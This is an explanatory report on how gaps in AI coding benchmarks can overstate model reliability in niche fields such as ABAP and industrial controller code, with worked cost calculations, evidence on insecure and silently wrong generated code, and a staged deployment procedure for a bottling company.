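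METR's update includes some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Public text about philosophy is plentiful, so a shortage of it probably doesn't explain the models' poor scoring. A program can't easily mark such work, which makes reinforcement learning harder to apply. Epoch AI, a research group, cautions that the recent acceleration in AI progress may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. A safety team looking for untested weaknesses should therefore ask whether a field's work can be marked automatically, as well as whether the field has much public code.

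The Remote Labor Index tests models on real freelance projects, many of them in design, architecture, animation and audio. A project counts as a success if human judges find the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Scale Labs lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.9%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

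Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% here and 99.1% on the public coding tasks, so a model's score can depend heavily on the kind of work tested. The gap is weak evidence about public code in particular because the two tests differ in many ways.

The index also has a selection effect, because clients can give freelancers only work that makes sense outside the company and files that they are willing to send. A bottling plant, for example, would not give its emergency-stop program to a freelancer. Work that companies keep private is therefore likely to be missing from the index as well.

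### Building a coverage table

A coverage table shows these omissions. It has one row for each field where people will use the model or where it could do harm. The exposure column uses the estimating sheet's grades of likely, possible and unlikely. The table below, for a company that owns a bottling plant, lists existing tests.

| Field | Likely exposure | Runnable tools | Tests included | Date of result |
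|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online ordering site | Likely | Free | SWE-bench Pro, second version | October 2026 |
| Stock and accounts in ABAP | Possible | SAP's developer trial system | 180 tasks from Wallraven and colleagues, mostly short exercises | August and September 2025 |
| Conveyor control | Unlikely | Controller vendor's software | AutoPLC, mainly whether code compiles | 2025 |
| Restart after an emergency stop, on this conveyor | Unlikely | Vendor's software and a simulation of the line | None | None |
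| Harm: finding flaws in open-source software | Likely | Free | CyberGym | April 2026 |
| Harm: attacks on industrial control systems | Unlikely | A purpose-built simulation | The AI Security Institute's industrial exercise | April 2026 |

To build such a table, a safety team can work through these steps:

1. List the fields from records of what people do at work, such as support requests and project plans. A list that starts from available tests will leave out whatever has no test.
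2. Add fields where misuse could cause serious harm, even if no customer has asked for them.
3. Split a field if its parts need different knowledge. Conveyor control and the restart after an emergency stop are separate rows for this reason.
4. Match each test to a row by looking at its tasks, not its title. A test called "multilingual" may contain seven popular languages.
5. Enter the date on which someone ran the test and the exact model. A result for an older model is a reason to retest.
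6. Leave a gap blank. Filling it with the model's average score would hide what the table is meant to reveal.

Dates matter. For example, the models in the ABAP study are now several releases old, so that row could be wrong by a wide margin.

#### A worked example

Suppose a test suite is 90% Python and 10% ABAP, and a company's own work is 40% Python, 40% ABAP and 20% controller code.

| Field | Pass rate | Share of the suite | Share of the company's work |
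|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| ABAP | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Controller code | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Weighted score | | 87% | 64% |

Each weighted score comes from multiplying the pass rates by the shares and adding the results:

suite = 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%

company = 0.4 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 64%.

The suite overstates the company's result by 23 points. Of these, 12 come from the suite having too much Python, because the model would score 75%, 12 points below its suite score, if the company did equal amounts of Python and ABAP and nothing else. The missing controller tasks account for the other 11.

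The company can work out a range for its score before it tests the controller code. Python and ABAP contribute 60 points, and the controller code can add between 0 and 20. If the Python and ABAP pass rates are right for the company's tasks, its true score is between 60% and 80%, so it can't reach the suite's 87%.

A weighted score is still a poor basis for approving the most dangerous work because it counts a failed stock report and a failed emergency stop as equally serious. The controller row therefore needs a separate decision.

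### Overstated reliability and understated danger

If an evaluation has poor coverage, a good average can overstate a model's reliability in a closed field, as the worked example shows. A low score can also understate the danger if a safety team tests the model in a closed field without the documents or tools that a user could obtain.

A model can score about two-thirds lower when the evaluator leaves information out of the prompt. Deng and colleagues normally gave models a list of requirements and the function names that the tests used. When they removed both, GPT-5's score on the public tasks fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Some good solutions probably failed the tests only because they used different names, so the drop is probably not all due to lower ability.

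In a closed field, the model might be missing a vendor's manual, a compiler or a few working programs. An insider at a plant or a well-funded group might have all of these. The remedies for Ascend C and Cangjie raised scores by tens of points without retraining the model. A safety team that runs a single test without giving the model any help can't rule out similar gains in industrial control.

The two purposes call for different test conditions:

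| Question | Help to give the model | How to treat an untested field |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff rely on it? | What staff will have on an ordinary day | As a possible failure |
| Could someone do harm with it? | The best documents, tools and prompts that a capable attacker could plausibly obtain | As a possible strength |

A team can therefore draw two conclusions from one blank row without contradicting itself. It can refuse to let the model edit conveyor programs because nobody has shown that the model is reliable, and it can restrict requests about attacking controllers because nobody has ruled out that the model could help.

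There is good evidence that some ability transfers between fields, so a model may be strong in a field that nobody has tested. The best score on the startups' private code rose from 17.8% in September 2025 to 51.5% within a year, although part of the rise may come from the newer harness. GPT-5.4 also mastered four esoteric languages once it had tools. Neither result would make sense if improvement in public code never carried over to anything else.

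The amount of transfer is much harder to predict, since Kimi K2.5 did far worse in those languages despite a similar score on public Python projects. Transfer also can't supply local facts such as a plant's wiring. The possibility of transfer is a good reason to treat untested fields as unknown rather than weak, but it doesn't justify giving them the average score.

A small trial can settle a large disagreement about transfer. Suppose one colleague expects a model to pass 90% of tasks in controller code, as it does in Python, and another expects it to fail most of them. If the model passes 4 of 20 representative tasks, its pass rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the 90% forecast is clearly wrong for those test conditions.

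### Whether AI reviewers miss the same mistakes

Companies increasingly use AI models to review code that other models wrote. If both models lack the same knowledge, the reviewing model may approve the other's mistakes. This matters most where an evaluation has a gap, because review may then be the only check before people use the code.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in its five most important comments, while Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%.

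Yang and colleagues also chose popular projects for this test, starting with the most-starred GitHub projects in five widely used languages and requiring each to have over 2,000 pull requests and 200 contributors. They then added 800 tasks from two private repositories at a large company, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. More of the private bugs required knowledge of the wider project, which explains part of the drop. The private repositories also averaged over 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source ones. As in SWE-bench Pro, a lower score on private code has several possible causes.

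The study also gives a rough check on whether people and AI miss the same bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs before the project accepted the change and missed the other half. Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed. Its failures therefore overlapped with human failures, though it still found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that reviewers had missed.

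Together, people and Claude Opus 5 would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. If their failures had been unrelated, the figure would have been

1 − (0.5 × 0.281) = 86.0%.

The overlap lowered the result by about four points. These figures compare people with a model, and the changes date back to 2015, so people wrote many of them without AI. The overlap between a model that writes code and a model that reviews it could be much larger, especially if they are the same model.

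Some of the failures that Yang and colleagues found would be serious on a closed platform. Reviewers sometimes accepted a misleading description of the change or misunderstood how an outside library behaves. They also rarely ran the code (Claude Opus 5 in 9.7% of its turns, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%). If neither the author nor the reviewer knows how a vendor's function block behaves after a power failure, rereading the program is unlikely to reveal the mistake.

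An invented example shows how far an average could mislead. Suppose a model writes 100 faulty controller programs, of which 60 contain ordinary logic mistakes and 40 misuse a vendor's function block. The reviewer catches 80% of the ordinary mistakes but only 10% of the others, so it finds 48 + 4 = 52 faults and misses 48. A manager who had seen only the 80% figure would expect it to miss 20.

A company can measure the overlap directly:

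1. Collect programs by the author model that failed tests or that an engineer found to be wrong.
2. Collect faulty programs by people, with mistakes of similar type and difficulty.
3. Give both sets to the same model, to a model from another developer and to an engineer, without revealing who wrote which.
4. Compare how many faults each reviewer misses in each set.
5. Repeat the test with the vendor's documentation and compiler.

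If the reviewing model misses 50% of the author model's faults but only 25% of comparable faults made by humans, the two models probably share blind spots. Switching to another developer's model may help less than expected, because developers train on much of the same public code and lack much of the same private code. For the conveyor program, a realistic simulation of the line or an engineer who knows the function block would be a more independent check than a second model.

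## Deciding where to deploy a model with uneven skill

Exposure estimates and test scores help a company judge how often a model will make mistakes in a field. To decide whether to use the model there, the company also needs to know whether anyone will notice the mistakes and what they cost. Let *e* be the chance of an error in a task, *u* the chance that nobody notices it in time, *C* the cost of an unnoticed error and *F* the cost of fixing one that somebody catches. Then

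expected cost per task = *e* × (*u* × *C* + (1 − *u*) × *F*).

The table applies this to invented figures for the company that owns the bottling plant.

| Work | Chance of error | Chance nobody notices | Cost if unnoticed | Cost of a fix | Expected cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the online ordering page, in JavaScript | 5% | 20% | $2,000 | $50 | $22 |
| One-off script in a very scarce language | 90% | 2% | $500 | $50 | $53 |
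| Stock report in ABAP | 25% | 40% | $20,000 | $50 | $2,008 |

The model is by far weakest in the scarce language, but nearly all its mistakes there stop the script from running. Mistakes in the stock report cost almost 40 times as much per task, because a faulty report can still run normally and lead someone to order the wrong amount of sugar.

In this example, better tests would save more money than a better model. If the model made half as many errors in the ABAP report, the expected cost would fall to about $1,004. With the same model, tests that cut the chance of missing an error from 40% to 5% would reduce it to about $262.

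Work that could injure someone, such as the conveyor's emergency-stop program, still needs a separate decision.

### Why partial familiarity can be worse than ignorance

A silent failure requires code that runs. If *r* is the chance that a program runs to the end and *w* is the chance that its answer is then wrong,

chance of a silent failure = *r* × *w*.

As a model learns a language, *r* rises and *w* falls, so silent failures can be most common when the model has partly learned the language. For example, if *r* starts at 5% and *w* at 70%, silent failures make up 3.5% of attempts. If further training raises *r* to 60% and lowers *w* to 35%, the share rises to 21%. It falls to about 8% once *r* reaches 95% and *w* reaches 8%.

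The LeetCode test by Gu and colleagues provides some direct evidence, because it counted wrong answers separately from programs that crashed or failed to compile. The DeepSeek figures below assume that two columns in the paper are swapped, which seems likely.

| Model | Language | Solved | Wrong answers, as a share of all attempts | Wrong answers, as a share of programs that ran to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
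| GPT-4o-mini | Python | 42% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Racket | 2% | 5% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Python | 68% | 7% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Racket | 17% | 3% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Python | 80% | 5% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Racket | 21% | 10% | 31% |

For all three models, a program that ran was more likely to be wrong in Racket than in Python. But GPT-4o-mini and Gemini produced fewer wrong answers overall in Racket, because most of their programs never ran. In Erlang, Gemini gave only 4 wrong answers in 3,011 attempts, whereas DeepSeek gave 373. DeepSeek was more useful because it solved far more of the problems, but it also produced far more code that a user might wrongly trust.

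ABAP seems to be in this middle range. In the ABAP study, nearly four in ten of GPT-5's first-attempt programs that passed SAP's syntax check then failed their unit tests. A developer without unit tests would have had no warning about many of these failures.

There is little evidence on silent failures because they are hard to count. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 failed programs in C, C++, Java and Rust, the largest such analysis so far. They left out programs that ran but gave wrong output, because judging those requires knowing what each program was meant to do. Their data therefore mostly covers mistakes that a user would notice.

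### Security flaws

Code can also pass every functional test and still be open to attack. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 119 small tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. They ran each program normally and then fed it an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. Among the newest flagship models, the share of attempts that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

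C was the least secure language for 27 of the 32 models, although public C code is plentiful. One reason is that C programmers often have to write their own safety routines, whereas a single call may be enough in Python or Go. Library design can matter even more. When a task involved checking a signed login token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python library requires the programmer to specify which signing method to accept before it will read a token, so nearly every Python program specified one.

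*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that popularity matters. The researchers asked 11 models to build 28 web services in each of 14 frameworks, toolkits that supply an application's basic structure. Models wrote fewer working services in less popular frameworks, and a larger share of the working ones had flaws that the researchers could exploit. But some of those frameworks are also more complex, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

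Models also write insecure code with popular languages and frameworks. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found weaknesses most often in JavaScript, ahead of Python, Java and Go. However, it scanned code for suspicious patterns, which is less reliable than attacking the running code. De Moura and colleagues, by contrast, found JavaScript among the safer languages. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), 26 of 28 services built with FastAPI, a popular Python framework, worked, but only 17 of the 26 were secure.

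Popularity is therefore a poor guide to security. None of these studies covers ABAP or controller languages, so a company that uses those languages has to run its own security tests. It can also give the model approved routines to call, since de Moura and colleagues found that models tend to use whatever the prompt provides. Most of the Python programs in their study copied an unsafe file loader from the prompt.

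### Outdated interfaces and invented packages

A library's interface is the set of functions it offers and the inputs they take. When the interface changes, code written for the old version may stop with an error or, worse, keep running and do something different.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on unchanged ones. Stating the version in the prompt didn't help, but adding the right documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The models had no tools in this test. An agent could look up the correct version, but Cipollone and colleagues point out that little prompts it to do so if the familiar call still runs.

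Documentation helps, but many programs still fail. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave older models a description of each of 270 recent changes to popular Python libraries. Of the programs written to follow the change, 43% ran. Full documentation raised this to 66%. Neither study included little-used libraries, so the extra risk from an obscure library that changes often is unknown.

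Models also invent names of packages, the ready-made pieces of software that programmers install from public registries. Normally the installation fails, which reveals the mistake. But if an attacker has registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names that five recent models mentioned did not exist. All five invented the same 104 names. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware.

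The evidence on popularity is mixed here too. Every model in Churilov's study invented names more often in Python than in JavaScript, though both languages have plenty of public code. An earlier test, *Importing Phantoms* (2025), found the highest average rate in Rust, at about 25%, and suggests scarce Rust code as a possible reason. But the median rate was higher in Python than in Rust. Comparing well-known packages with obscure ones in the same language would be a more direct test, which neither study does.

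### How models steer users towards familiar tools

A model can also affect a project by choosing its language and libraries. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025; first released as *LLMs Love Python*) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with prompts that left these choices open.

One study tested models' choice of libraries on 525 Python tasks, with three answers per task. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. In up to 45% of the tasks where a model used NumPy, a library for numerical work, the reference solution didn't use it. The prompt required the models to use an external library, which may have encouraged the extra use of NumPy, but other wordings gave similar results. The models never used Polars, a newer and faster-growing alternative to the data library pandas.

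To test language choice, the researchers described five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a low-latency trading platform, and asked each model for the initial code 100 times. Python was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%). No model used Rust, which suits several of these projects. The researchers also asked the models to rank languages for the same projects, and the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 cases.

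These models are old, and many developers name a language in the prompt. Agents that work in existing projects may also behave differently. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed and found that only 1.3% added a new library. The agents also used a wide variety of libraries. A model is therefore most likely to steer the user at the start of a project, particularly if the user can't judge its choice.

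Gu and colleagues tested how well coding assistants build applications when the user chooses the tools. Assistants running Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5 built 17 applications, such as a library management system, on each of six stacks (combinations of frameworks used to build an application). The experimenter wrote no code and only passed error messages and reports of missing functions back to the assistant. The three most established stacks usually produced a working application within one to three attempts. With Svelte and FastAPI, or with SolidJS and Actix, many applications took more than five attempts or never worked.

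In a comparison of tools for more specialised jobs, such as chatbots and log analysis, mainstream stacks needed one or two rounds of correction, intermediate ones two or three, and niche ones often five to ten.

Popularity alone can't explain these results. Gu and colleagues count more GitHub stars for FastAPI than for Django, which was in one of the three successful stacks. Actix uses Rust, whose strict compiler may have used some of the extra rounds to catch errors that other languages would have left hidden. The number of rounds is a better measure of a developer's lost time than of the finished program's danger.

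### Whether the effect feeds itself

Gu and colleagues suggest that these differences could reinforce themselves:

1. Models write better code with popular tools.
2. Developers therefore choose those tools more often.
3. They publish more code that uses them.
4. Later models train on that code and improve further.

Good evidence shows that models are weaker in languages with very little public code, but there is much less evidence that this affects which languages developers choose. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 GitHub developers who started using the coding agent Claude Code. In the month they adopted it, they worked in about 2.5 more languages on average, up from 0.9. About two-thirds of the increase remained after the researchers excluded code written with Claude. Some developers may have adopted the agent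 because they were about to use a new language, so the agent may not have caused the whole increase. Still, the result suggests agents can help people use unfamiliar languages as well as steer them towards popular ones.

GitHub data doesn't show a simple shift towards languages that are already common, either. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that agent use was about as common in Dart, Ruby, Swift and PHP as in the major languages, though data on rarer languages was limited. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), Rust's share was 10.5% among new projects and 5.3% among old ones, while the share of Java, which has far more public code, was 0.7% among new projects and 3.1% among old ones.

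AI may be making public code more uniform. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found that variable and function names have become less varied in recent GitHub projects, and that variety fell markedly around 2023 and 2024 in several languages. The timing fits the spread of AI assistants but doesn't prove that they caused the change. None of these studies measured whether the resulting code made a later model better at popular tools, so the full feedback loop remains a hypothesis.

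Even a real loop need not run away. Suppose that each improvement in a model's skill eventually leads to a further improvement *g* times as large. If *g* is below 1, the total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *g*).

The loop adds 11% to the original improvement at *g* = 0.1 and doubles it at *g* = 0.5. For Python, *g* is probably small, because scores change little once a language has tens of thousands of well-starred projects. It could be larger for a language near the threshold where scores drop. Companies can act on the measured differences in skill without knowing *g*.

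### A deployment procedure

The following steps limit the damage if a forecast of the model's skill turns out to be wrong:

1. **Have specialists write acceptance tests.** People who know the field should choose real tasks, decide what a correct result looks like and keep some of the tests hidden from the model.
2. **Start with reversible work.** In a pilot, the company should be able to discard the model's output and carry on as before. If the work updates records or moves machinery, the pilot should use a copy or a simulation.
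3. **Set limits for each field.** A good result on the ordering page should not give the model access to accounts or conveyor programs. Account permissions enforce this better than an instruction in a prompt.
4. **Put human reviewers where tests are weak.** They need to know the field and have enough time to check the results as well as read the code.
5. **Retest after every model change.** New instructions, tools or documentation can also alter the results.

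Newer models are usually better, but an upgrade can bring back old mistakes. de Moura and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, was less secure than GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, on most of the 16 kinds of weakness they examined most closely. A company should therefore compare results on individual tests as well as the total. Suppose the old model passes 57 of 60 tests and the new one passes 58 but fails two that the old one passed. If those two tests cover payments, the company may have good reason to delay the upgrade.

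### A worked case: moving ABAP reports

Suppose the bottling company wants to move 400 ABAP reports from an old SAP system to S/4HANA, SAP's current business software, and have the model convert the code. Many visible failures will do little harm because SAP's checks will catch them.

The move can also cause silent failures. The old database may have returned rows in a convenient order even if the program didn't specify one. The new database may use a different order, so a report that takes the first row could use the wrong price. S/4HANA also allows product numbers of up to 40 characters, compared with 18 in older systems. A report that still keeps only the first 18 could combine the stock of two products.

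The company first runs the old reports on a fixed copy of its data and saves the output. ABAP developers and accountants check this output, because an old report may be wrong, and add difficult cases such as returned goods, empty results and long product numbers. They then group the reports by how much harm an error could do and choose test reports at random from each group.

An unnoticed error here means wrong output from a converted report that has passed SAP's checks and the review planned for its group. The thresholds are judgements that another company might set differently.

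| Reports | Number | Model's role and review | Threshold before the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that staff only read | 250 | Converts the code; a developer checks one in ten | At most 2 unnoticed errors in 60 test reports |
| Stock and purchasing | 120 | Converts the code; a developer reviews every report | No unnoticed errors in 60 test reports |
| Account postings and tax | 30 | Produces a draft; a developer and an accountant approve every report | Correct output from all 30 |

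Two errors in 60 lists would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 10%. The company can accept that rate during a pilot, because staff can still compare a suspicious list with the old system.

Even if the test finds no errors in the stock and purchasing reports, the company should assume that a few faulty ones could remain. The test covers half of the 120 reports, so each faulty report has a one-in-two chance of being left out, and the chance that four would all be left out is about 1 in 16. A single error in the postings and tax reports could be serious, and that group is small enough to test in full.

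In the pilot, both systems run side by side through one month-end close. The old system remains the official record, and a program compares every pair of outputs. The company stops the rollout if:

- a posting or tax report produces a wrong total after both people have approved it;
- the comparison finds a second unnoticed error among the stock and purchasing reports;
- checking and correcting the model's work takes longer than converting the reports by hand;
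- the supplier changes the model, until the new version has passed the same tests.

When someone finds the first error that went unnoticed in a stock or purchasing report, developers search all 400 reports for the same cause. If the cause is unsorted data, for example, the postings could have the same fault, and the company should pause every group that might be affected. If the fault affects only one report's layout, the others can continue.

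Success would justify using the model to convert the remaining reports of the same kinds, but not to write new tax calculations, which can't be checked against the old system's output, or to edit the conveyor programs.
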